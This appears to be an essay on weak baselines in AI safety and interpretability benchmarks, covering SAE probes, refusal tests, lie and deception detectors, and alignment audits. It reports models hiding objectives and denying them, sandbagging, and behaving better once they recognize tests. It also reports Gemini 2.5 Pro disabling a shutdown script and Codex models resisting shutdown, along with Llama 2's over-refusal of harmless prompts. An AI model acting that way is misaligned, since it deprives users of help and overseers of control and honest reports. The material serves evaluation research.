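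Sam Marks, who had co-written an earlier paper on using SAE features to correct a biased classifier, disagreed about what the probing showed. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not give probes that generalize better. The experiment tests whether a classifier becomes more robust when it relies on a few sensible concepts, and it might not, however good the SAE is. Smith and colleagues partly concede this, since "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts.

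The objection defends SAEs as a description of the model, but it is a weak defense of them as a tool for catching harmful requests, which the linear probe does better and with less compute. Marks thinks that losing to ordinary baselines should often lower people's estimate of interpretability as a whole, not only of SAEs. He doesn't count a linear probe used purely as a classifier as an interpretability method, because nobody looks at the direction it has learned.

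### What SAEBench and MIB supply

SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, scores SAEs on a range of tests and mainly compares them with other SAEs. One test checks whether single features correspond to known concepts, such as a person's profession or the language of a text. Another, called RAVEL, replaces part of the model's activations for "Paris" with the matching part for "Tokyo". If the edit works well, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

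A ranking of SAEs can show which design is best, but not whether the best one is any good. Recommender research had the same problem when neural methods competed mainly with each other. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes built on SAEs that the SAEBench team had trained, covering eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant, and ordinary probes had already done better than SAE probes in the earlier comparison.

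MIB, by Mueller and colleagues, includes methods that don't use SAEs. It tests whether a method can find the parts of a model that carry out a task, and whether it can find where the model stores an intermediate result, such as the carried 1 in an addition. According to *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a later steering benchmark, attribution methods and distributed alignment search both did better than SAE features in MIB. Attribution estimates how much each part of the model contributes to an answer. Distributed alignment search uses labelled examples to learn which directions in the activations hold the intermediate result. Mueller and colleagues also found that SAE features did no better than raw activations, the minimum baseline for a method meant to turn those activations into something more meaningful.

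### SAEs against partly random SAEs

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea behind the 2018 saliency tests to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE has an encoder, which decides which features are active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in the activations. The researchers filled one of the two with random numbers, froze it, and trained the rest as usual. In a milder version, they let the decoder's directions move during training, but only close to their random starting points. If SAEBench-style tests reward real discoveries, a normal SAE should easily outscore these partly random versions.

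| Test | Normal SAE | Directions kept near random start | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Concept detection with one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing facts (RAVEL) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The first row is for one SAE design, and the other two are for another. A language model could also describe the features almost as easily in the version with directions near their random start, which scored 0.88. The normal SAE scored 0.90.

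Most of the near-ties come from that milder version, which is less random than it sounds. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, where 1 is the same direction and 0 is a right angle. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still reach 0.6 with any target at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training could therefore still change the directions substantially. The fully random versions reproduced the activations much less well and were worse at editing facts.

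The case for learned features is weakest in single-feature detection, where random directions did as well as learned ones. Random directions scored 0.70, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck.

A test on artificial data supports the same criticism. Korznikov and colleagues made activations by adding up a few of 3,200 known features at a time, so they could check which features an SAE had found. In the more realistic of two versions, four SAE designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth found 43%. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

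Korznikov and colleagues say their work criticizes the tests and does not judge SAEs themselves. They propose the partly random SAEs as a standard check for new designs. Training one takes about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor, so researchers would be more likely to use the check if a benchmark's makers ran it once and published the scores.

### Discovering unknown concepts

Nearly all of these tests begin with a concept that has already been named. Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that SAEs have failed on tasks involving known concepts and succeeded at discovering unknown ones. If you know what you are looking for and have examples of it, a method that learns from those examples will do better than an SAE. An SAE needs no such examples, so it can find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

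While preparing data for Google DeepMind's project, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed this and similar flaws before the final comparison, so the linear probe's near-perfect score was partly due to the SAEs it outperformed. The researchers doubt they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone.

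Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE feature to discover that, in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop. They then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation, so the probe would have revealed the pattern just as well. SAEs still have a practical advantage here because descriptions of their features are already online, and they can separate several causes where a single probe shows only one.

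Marks is most hopeful about a different use, when you know what you want to remove but have no examples that isolate it. His earlier work used SAE features, without any gender labels, to remove gender information from a classifier that guessed people's professions partly from their gender. Later work found that deleting gendered words from the text also did well. He concludes that the task was easier than he had thought, and he is now less confident that the approach would work on a more complicated one. He still thinks interpretability could in principle solve problems of this kind, where almost no other technique has a chance.

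The case for discovery currently relies on examples like these, and none of the benchmarks described here compares it with a simple baseline. One possible baseline is the search that Kantamneni and colleagues ran with an ordinary probe. Another would be to show a language model the two sets of texts and ask how they differ.

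## What would a simple baseline be in an AI safety evaluation?

One way to compare two AI models is to have a language model describe how they differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared an improved version of this method with one based on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The two methods did about equally well, though the language model's descriptions were usually more abstract.

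Other safety evaluations can have even simpler baselines. A model can pass some refusal tests by refusing every request, and a bigger model will score higher on many safety benchmarks without any safety work.

### Refusing everything

Many safety tests send a model harmful requests and count how many it refuses. A simple baseline for these tests is a program that answers every message with "I can't help with that." It ignores the request, much as the most-popular list ignores the user. Because this program gets a perfect score, which no model can beat, the tests also need harmless requests.

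*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process (a running program). It also has 200 harmful prompts, made by changing the harmless ones as little as possible, so that "a Python process" becomes "a person". It includes these because a model that complies with everything would get a perfect score on the harmless prompts.

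Suppose four invented models take a test with these numbers of prompts:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 200 of 200 | 0 of 250 | 50% |
| Answers everything | 0 of 200 | 250 of 250 | 50% |
| Refuses if it sees an alarming word | 190 of 200 | 25 of 250 | 52.5% |
| Weighs each request | 180 of 200 | 235 of 250 | 92% |

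The most sensible model comes third on the harmful requests alone. It comes out far ahead if we average the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered. This average gives 50% to both a model that refuses everything and a model that answers everything, whatever the mix of prompts. Plain accuracy depends on the mix, and here it would give them 44% and 56%, only because the test has more harmless prompts.

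The word filter in the third row is a better minimum baseline than refusing everything, since it would do well on a test whose harmless prompts were all about cooking or geography. XSTest's prompts are designed to detect models that behave like this filter, and in 2023 the behaviour showed up in Meta's Llama 2. With its original system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It refused to say where to buy a can of coke. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the harmless prompts and all but one of the harmful ones. These models are long out of date, but Llama 2's developers dropped the system prompt after an early draft of the paper and other criticism.

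Readers also have to check whether a benchmark treats more refusals as better or worse. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, lists some that reward refusing harmful requests and others that reward not refusing safe ones. Evaluations of jailbreak defences have a similar problem. If the only measure is how many attacks fail, a defence that makes the model answer every message with gibberish gets the best possible score.

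### Scores that rise with general ability

A more capable model gets more questions right, including questions on safety tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how far safety benchmarks simply track this general ability:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability tests, including school mathematics and general knowledge, and put all the tests on the same scale.
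2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of those scores along which the models differed most. This sum captured 70.8% of the variation, and each model's value became its capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

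When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation for n models is

```
correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / ( n × (n² − 1) )
```

If two lists rank five models in the same order except that the top two are swapped, the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The correlation ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite rankings.

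| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as judged by a language model | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behaviour in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

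For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. TruthfulQA scores therefore track general ability more closely than many ability tests track one another. They also had a correlation of 0.83 with the amount of compute used in training. The trivial way to raise a TruthfulQA score is to train a bigger model. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present such a gain as progress on safety.

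The typical score of models with similar general ability can serve as a baseline. Suppose a developer releases a model with a new honesty technique, and it scores 66 on TruthfulQA, up from 60 for the old model. If other models as capable as the new one typically score 65, the technique accounts for at most about one point of the gain.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the subject being measured. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better. Suppose one model is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 and the second 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9²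 = 0.09. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.955 between Brier scores and accuracy on one test, but only 0.20 for a measure that isolates calibration error. They add that the Brier score may still be fair for comparing calibration techniques on a single model.

A benchmark can correlate highly with ability and still be useful. Two equally capable models can differ on TruthfulQA because one had better safety training. The models ranged from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion, and over a range that wide, scores on almost any test that requires understanding the question will rise with ability. The developers of the most capable models may also do the most safety training, which would produce a correlation even if ability did not directly raise the score. This can't be the whole explanation, since TruthfulQA still had a correlation of 0.70 among base models, which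 have not been trained as chat assistants.

Another objection is that alignment research matters even if today's scores rise with ability, because a model's abilities might carry over to new situations while its good behaviour does not. Ren and colleagues reply that if such failures persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks are not capturing them. That is a sound criticism of the benchmarks, but it doesn't weaken the case for the research. Ren and colleagues also stress that a low correlation with ability doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, because a test that measured nothing would also have one. They tested models from 2024 or earlier, so the individual figures may well have changed.

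More recently, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) ran four lie detectors on 31 models that had been told to lie about facts they could otherwise state correctly. All four worked better on more capable models, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. A new detector tested on a newer, more capable model could therefore score higher than an older one without being a better detector.

### Can a detector that only reads the transcript keep up?

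The natural baseline for a white-box lie detector, such as a probe, is a black-box detector, which uses only the model's written output. Black-box detectors range from word counts to a leading language model, and how much internal access seems to help depends heavily on which one researchers choose.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small detectors with increasing access to four language models. On average, access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A detector with access to one hidden layer scored 0.92 after training on 100 transcripts, compared with 0.90 for a detector trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to any hidden layers.

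However, the text-only detector used little more than compressed word counts, like the bag-of-words classifier in AxBench. The models were asked whether simple factual statements were true, and lied by giving the wrong answer. A language model with the relevant factual knowledge would probably catch most of these lies from the text alone, so 0.13 likely overestimates how much activations add to a strong text-only detector. The detectors with full access also transferred poorly. Their AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but 0.67 on new kinds.

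Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, used a stronger baseline. They gave AI agents an ordinary task and a secret side task, and tested whether a detector could tell when an agent was working on the secret one. The baseline was a language model that read the agent's actions, but not its reasoning, and rated how suspicious each step was. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of scenarios and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitor of this kind.

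The gap was larger at a low false-alarm rate, which is what matters in practice. If an agent takes 10,000 innocent steps, even a 1% rate means 100 needless alerts. At that rate, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the suspicious steps than a monitor using the language model Kimi K3 did, on the agent where the gap was largest. The probe is also much cheaper to run.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the probes were trained on about 153,000 labelled examples, while the monitors were general-purpose language models. Second, a stronger black-box monitor may be possible. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as monitors, but these did worse than the best open models because their providers blocked requests. According to Goyal and colleagues, an earlier comparison by Parrack and others in 2025 also found only a slight advantage for white-box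 probes.

A black-box detector has even more evidence if it can read the model's reasoning. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, such as their belief that the user was female, and to deny it when asked. GPT-5.5 Pro, reading both reasoning and answers, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so guessing gets 0.5). Two kinds of probe scored 0.65 and 0.52. But the researchers had discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden beliefs, to make sure the models really held them. This gave GPT-5.5 Pro an advantage it would not have with a model whose reasoning didn't reveal its beliefs.

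The probes may also have been too weak. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested seven of the same trained models and one of their own, using probes that were trained on more data and read several layers. Their main probe had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on five of the eight models. The best probe by Cooney and colleagues had reached 0.75 on their models, although the two teams selected their test answers differently.

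One of Hollinsworth and colleagues' baselines did about as well as the main probe, even though this looks like a clear case for internal access. Two models can give the same denial when only one of them is lying, so someone who sees only the denial can't do better than guess. For this baseline, they asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and measured how likely it was to answer "No" rather than "Yes", whichever answer it would actually give. This needs the model's word probabilities but no activations or trained probe. Its median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the main probe.

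Errors can inflate a detector's score too. Cooney and colleagues reran a 2025 probe whose inventors had reported that it caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. When Cooney and colleagues corrected a mistake they found in the code that set the alarm threshold, the probe caught 73.2%.

### Plain questioning in audits for planted behaviours

In an alignment audit, an investigator looks for unwanted behaviour without knowing what it is. To test auditing methods, researchers plant a behaviour in a model, train the model not to admit it, and check whether investigators can find it. The simplest method is to chat with the model.

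In a 2025 contest that Sam Marks and others ran, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective. The team that failed had only black-box access, but Goyal and colleagues mention that a successful team had the training data as well as the model's weights. The contest therefore does not show how much the weights alone contributed.

Another contest, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), used models that deliberately did badly on tests. Its rules prevented investigators from winning by accusing every model, the auditing equivalent of refusing everything. To win, they had to assign at least 90% confidence of guilt to every guilty model and at most 50% to every innocent one. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten detection methods, some of them white-box, failed to identify the guilty models reliably.

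In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the audit many times. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a bias towards Russia's interests, in four versions each, which gave 56 models. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses each time. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

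| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the chat, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. They get the model to continue text, write what a user might say next, or finish an answer that begins with words like "My secret is". The helper model supplies many varied prompts. Without it, the tools did no better than ordinary chat, so the gain came largely from how the tools were used. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) had also found that black-box techniques of this kind worked best, although its white-box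 techniques did beat simple baselines.

White-box tools helped with some AuditBench models. The researchers taught half of the models their behaviour through documents describing it and half through example conversations, and used two methods to train them against confessing it. For the document-trained models, white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% with the weaker method, but lowered it by three or four percentage points with the stronger one. In one case, plain chat found a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts and SAEs found it in 8, but writing the start of the model's answer, with the helper, found it in 15.

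The headline figure for text completion also needs some caution. Text completion did best on models trained on documents, where it succeeded more than 80% of the time, probably because a model asked to continue raw text will reproduce something like its training documents. On the hardest group, models trained on conversations with the stronger method against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A company worried about a model like these would have little reason to prefer any of the tools to ordinary chat.

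The best result so far does need access to the weights. It comes from an introspection adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe the behaviours it has learned. Shenoy and colleagues trained one on about 600 models with known behaviours, and it raised the agent's success rate on AuditBench to 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best white-box tool. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best black-box tool, so the adapter's lead may be only one percentage point.

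*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of models with planted biases about race, gender or age. Success at finding the bias through black-box questioning correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. A model that left the bias out of its reasoning would be a harder test, and a better one for interpretability tools.

None of AuditBench's 13 set-ups tests the simplest baseline, which is to make ten guesses without querying the model. Any investigator might suspect some of the planted behaviours, such as flattery. Someone who had seen the list of 14 behaviours could name any ten and be right 71% of the time, more often than the agent was with any of the tools. The list is now public, so future agents may have seen it during training. Running the agent without access to the model would show how much of its score comes from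 guessing.

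## Which lessons carry over to AI safety benchmarks, and where does the comparison fail?

The history of search and recommender research supports an argument from precedent about how to build benchmarks:

1. Researchers tune their own methods more carefully than the methods they compare them with.
2. A gain over a weak baseline is a poor guide to whether a method would improve a strong system.
3. No single author can get the best score out of every competing method.
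4. Benchmark makers should therefore supply tuned baselines, and the field should reward people who improve them.

Rendle and colleagues come closest to making the whole argument, but their evidence is about recommenders, so the argument applies to AI safety only by analogy.

Similar complaints have spread from one field to another before. When Lin accused search researchers of beating weak baselines, he started from a 2018 paper in which Sculley and others criticized the research culture of machine learning as a whole for valuing "wins" over knowledge. They cited cases where better tuning could explain the apparent advances of neural networks.

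*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar complaint from critics, who say that interpretability researchers have left out baselines that don't involve interpretability and judged their own tools too leniently. One critic, Krishnan, argued in 2020 that researchers treat interpretability as the problem to solve, when it is only one possible way to solve other problems. For example, a bank that wants its loan model to stop discriminating might be able to retrain and retest the model without explaining how it works.

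### Which premises have evidence in safety research?

The best evidence that safety researchers under-tune competing methods comes from SAE probes, which lost much of their apparent advantage when Kantamneni and colleagues added a better ordinary probe. They also reviewed earlier reports that SAEs had helped with practical tasks, and found that each studied a single example, with baselines of varying rigor.

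*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns against attributing every such disagreement to the baseline. Another study found that SAE classifiers outperformed probes that used only the last token. Researchers would have to match the studies' models, data, feature selection and classifiers to learn how much of that advantage came from the weak baseline.

These cases show that weak baselines occur in safety research, but not how often. Armstrong's group and Shehzad and Jannach could say more about their own fields because they surveyed papers systematically. Researchers also sometimes neglect the method they are comparing with the baselines. For example, SAEs steered better than they had in AxBench once other researchers chose and labelled the features with more care. The first premise should probably be that researchers under-tune any method that isn't their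 own.

There is less evidence on whether gains carry over to strong systems. Kantamneni and colleagues found no gain from adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary probes, while another study found some gain from adding activation steering to a good prompt. Neither study tested nearly as many systems as Kharazmi and colleagues, who used 71 search systems. There is some reason to expect gains to add up more often in safety, because a probe and a monitor that reads the transcript use different evidence and may make different mistakes, whereas RM3 and a thesaurus both supply missing words.

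It is easier to show that one author can't run every baseline well. When two teams tested probes on largely the same set of deceptive models, one team's probes did much better than the other's. Kantamneni and colleagues, who were unusually careful, allowed every method ten settings. That is plenty for logistic regression, which had only the penalty on large weights to adjust. But XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had eight things to adjust. Trying every combination of just two values for each would take 256 runs, so ten randomly chosen settings may have left it well short of its best performance.

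Some competing methods come from outside the safety literature, so even experienced SAE researchers may never have run them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests comparing SAEs with older methods such as K-SVD, from 2006, which also break data into a few active components. It cites work suggesting that the main advantage of SAEs is speed.

*A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* observes that badly tuned baselines persist fifteen years after Armstrong's group raised the problem, though reproducibility has clearly improved over the past decade. This record weakens the objection that authors should simply try harder, which one could raise even if all three premises hold.

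Someone would also need to check the baselines that a safety benchmark supplies. Lin's group found in *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* that BRIGHT's published BM25 scores differed notably from the scores the group got with Anserini, because BRIGHT had implemented BM25 differently.

### Who decides what counts as deception?

A NIST assessor can decide whether a document is relevant by reading it, though assessors sometimes disagree. But to label a model's answer as deceptive, a researcher has to know what the model believes and is trying to achieve. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the main obstacle to progress is a lack of examples that researchers can label with confidence.

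Safety researchers want to detect strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. An opossum that plays dead doesn't qualify, because it acts on instinct. A poker player's bluff does, because it depends on what she expects her opponent to believe. Researchers once trained a model to give wrong answers to users named Alice, but it may have learned only to react to the name. Testing this would require changing the situation to see whether the model adjusts. Similarly, a dog that whines at the door to be let out to play may be acting on habit if it keeps whining when its owner clearly doubts it.

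Two other problems come from how researchers get models to deceive. They often use a fictional scenario that encourages lying, which the model may treat as an instruction to play a character. A prompt can also seem to change what a model believes, so its answer contradicts its answers to other prompts but may be honest in that context.

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds:

- detecting any statement the model believes to be false, whatever its motive;
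- taking labels from the model's written reasoning;
- training models to deceive;
- collecting examples from real use;
- hoping that detectors trained on simple deception will also work on complex deception.

They find some value in all of these but don't think they are enough.

Built-in baselines can't fix wrong labels. If the labels actually record role-play rather than deception, a well-tuned baseline only helps researchers compare role-play detectors more precisely. Wrong labels also limit how well an accurate detector can score. Suppose 10% of the transcripts labelled deceptive are honest and 10% of those labelled honest are deceptive. A perfect detector would then have an AUROC of only 0.90, and a method could reliably score higher only by repeating the labellers' mistakes.

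Simple baselines can, however, help find bad labels. In the Alice case, a program that looks for "Alice" in the prompt would get a perfect score. A benchmark could therefore include a classifier that is given only the instructions, not the model's answer. If it scored well, users would know that the labels mostly follow the scenario.

Explanations of a model's internals have no answer key either, so researchers rely on indirect measures. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that, in vision models, standard measures of the interpretability of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not correlate with one another or with a caption-based score that a user study had supported. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. Two measures were clearly lower for the untrained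 SAE and the random activations, two others barely changed, and one was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar check with their partly random SAEs. The lack of an answer key in this area strengthens the case for built-in minimum baselines, because they are an easy way to test whether the measure works at all.

### What if the model recognizes the test?

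A language model may behave better when it recognizes a test, whereas a document stays the same when someone tests a search engine. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

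The direction might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have changed more than the model's awareness of the test. Nanda and colleagues doubt this but say researchers should check. One useful control is to subtract a random direction of the same length. If that also produced a rate of 8%, the likely cause would be damage to the model.

The effect on built-in baselines depends on what the benchmark tests. A benchmark for detectors can store transcripts and activations, which stay fixed, so detectors' scores on them remain comparable. The stored examples may still be unrealistic if the model recognized the test when it produced them.

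Comparing models' behaviour is harder. If an older model misbehaved in 5% of tests and a newer one in none, the newer one may be safer or just better at recognizing tests. A better baseline would be the newer model with its awareness of the test suppressed, as in Anthropic's experiment.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses eight safety benchmarks and 192 models to estimate properties of each question, such as its difficulty. In principle, a model that fails on purpose can be detected by an unusual pattern of answers, such as missing easy questions while getting hard ones right. The method detected naive sandbagging (crude deliberate underperformance), but a more capable model might fake a plausible pattern.

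### Baselines that improve with every new model

BM25 run with the same program and settings will get the same score on Robust04 next year as it does now, but a prompting baseline can improve every time someone releases a better model. In AxBench, prompting worked much better on the larger Gemma model than on the smaller one. A detector that uses a language model to judge a transcript could likewise improve without any work by safety researchers.

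This strengthens the case for built-in baselines. An author who has spent a year on a method has little reason to rerun the comparison with a model released last week. But a stored score goes out of date quickly, so the benchmark's makers should also supply the prompt and code, and rerun them when a much better model appears. They should put the model's version and date next to each score. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, calls for evaluations tied to fixed versions. A model's name may not identify the version, because a provider can change the model without renaming it. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that its statistical method can also detect such changes.

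Ren and colleagues argue that safety research should make models safer than ordinary development would. An updated prompting baseline makes this easier to judge. Suppose a new detector scores 0.91 in January, when the best prompted model scores 0.84. If a newer prompted model reaches 0.92 by December, waiting would have brought a larger gain than the research did. The detector might still be worth having if it is much cheaper to run.

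### The average and the worst case

Search researchers usually report an average over many topics, which is reasonable because someone who gets poor results can search again. But in safety, a single failure may cause serious harm, and attackers look for such failures.

Suppose two detectors face ten kinds of attack. Detector A catches 95% of every kind, while detector B catches all attacks of nine kinds but only half of the tenth. Both average 95%, yet an attacker who knows B's weakness gets past B half the time. Repeated attempts can also get past A. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Ulurmak and Kurban's research agenda includes a threat model, set in advance, that allows for repeated attempts.

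Benchmark makers should still build in baselines, but they should publish each baseline's score for every kind of attack, because the baseline with the best average may not be the best against the most dangerous attack.

A method can also be useful without beating the baselines on average, if it catches attacks they miss. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* makes the related point that interpretability methods don't always have to outperform other methods, because they may have their own advantages when used alongside those methods.

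According to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, about ten well-chosen questions can predict a model's score on several benchmarks, which cuts the cost of evaluation by 97% to 99%. This would make it much easier to rerun baselines. But ten questions that predict a model's overall score could easily miss the one kind of request it handles dangerously.

### Does work aimed at understanding need a baseline?

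Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged its progress mainly by how accurately and sparsely they reproduced activations. The team now considers this a mistake, because nobody knew how much a given amount of error mattered in practice. It recommends choosing a "proxy task", an objective test that stands in for the real goal, and trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's reasoning. It advises researchers to develop something new only when these fail.

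In one investigation, the team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied, so they ended the investigation. Another group, Palisade, later found that some Codex models still occasionally resisted. This is a good example of researchers answering a question with a low-effort method, though it doesn't show that a white-box method would have failed.

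Nanda and colleagues say that someone who claims to have a better method has to compare it with baselines, while someone who claims to understand something has to make non-trivial predictions and test them. This distinction seems sensible, and it means that ranking by score is the wrong test for some interpretability work.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the two standards can't coexist because the metric crowds out understanding, so researchers should commit to one or the other. A commenter on the team's post objected to judging research by its expected impact, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their work would change the world. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic ran the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, prefers to explore freely and use objective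 tasks mainly as a final check.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility* is more sympathetic but points out that Nanda and colleagues never explain how to notice when a proxy task no longer tracks the real goal. They do recommend looking for such failures, and give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". Such a detector could score very well on a benchmark and still miss real strategic deception. A keyword baseline would expose this weakness in the test, because a program that searches for such phrases would score just as well.

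An explanation of how a model works can also be tested against a baseline. Suppose researchers explain how a model decides to refuse requests, then use the explanation to predict the effects of 20 changes to the model and get 16 right. If a language model that hasn't seen the explanation gets 15 right, the explanation has added very little, whereas a score of 8 would make the explanation much more convincing.

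### A worked design for a detector benchmark

The results in this example are invented. A benchmark for deception detectors has a test set of 1,000 stored transcripts, half deceptive and half honest, along with the model's activations. Its makers tune and publish a set of baselines. A researcher then submits a new white-box detector with an AUROC of 0.91.

| Baseline | AUROC | Lead of the new method | What the researcher can still claim |
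|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.41 | It detects deception |
| Keyword classifier | 0.71 | 0.20 | It detects more than the wording gives away |
| Prompted language model | 0.88 | 0.03 | It is slightly better than asking a language model |
| Tuned probe | 0.90 | 0.01 | It is about as good as an ordinary probe |

The keyword classifier beats chance by about half as much as the new method does. The prompted model closes most of the remaining gap, and it needs no access to the model's internals. Without these rows, a reader would see only that the new method scores 0.91, far above chance.

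The last 0.01 may not be real either. With 500 transcripts of each kind, a standard formula gives each score a standard error of about 0.01. Testing both methods on the same transcripts makes the comparison more precise, but the benchmark would probably need several thousand transcripts to confirm a lead this small. Labelling errors also limit the scores, since even a perfect detector would score only about 0.91 if 9% of each group were mislabelled.

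The methods should also have equal tuning budgets. The makers could try 40 configurations of each method and give every method the same labelled examples, with separate transcripts for tuning. For the prompted model, the configurations would be different prompts. Trying the same number of configurations doesn't guarantee each method an equal chance, as XGBoost's eight adjustable settings showed, so someone who knows each method should choose what to vary.

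Too much tuning can also backfire. *autoresearching a better msmarco bm25* (2026), a blog post, describes an automated search for improvements to BM25. The search produced a version that ignored the words "medicine" and "vacation" because this happened to help on the small validation sample. An AI agent that rewrites a detector's prompt hundreds of times could make a similar mistake. The final scores should therefore come from transcripts not used for tuning, including some with new kinds of deception.

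The next step is to test whether the new method adds anything to the strongest baseline. To allow this, the benchmark's makers must publish each baseline's score on every tuning and test transcript, not just its overall AUROC. The researcher can then take a weighted average of the new method's score and the probe's, choosing the weight on the tuning transcripts. Kantamneni and colleagues instead picked one method for each dataset, which can't show whether two methods catch different examples within a dataset.

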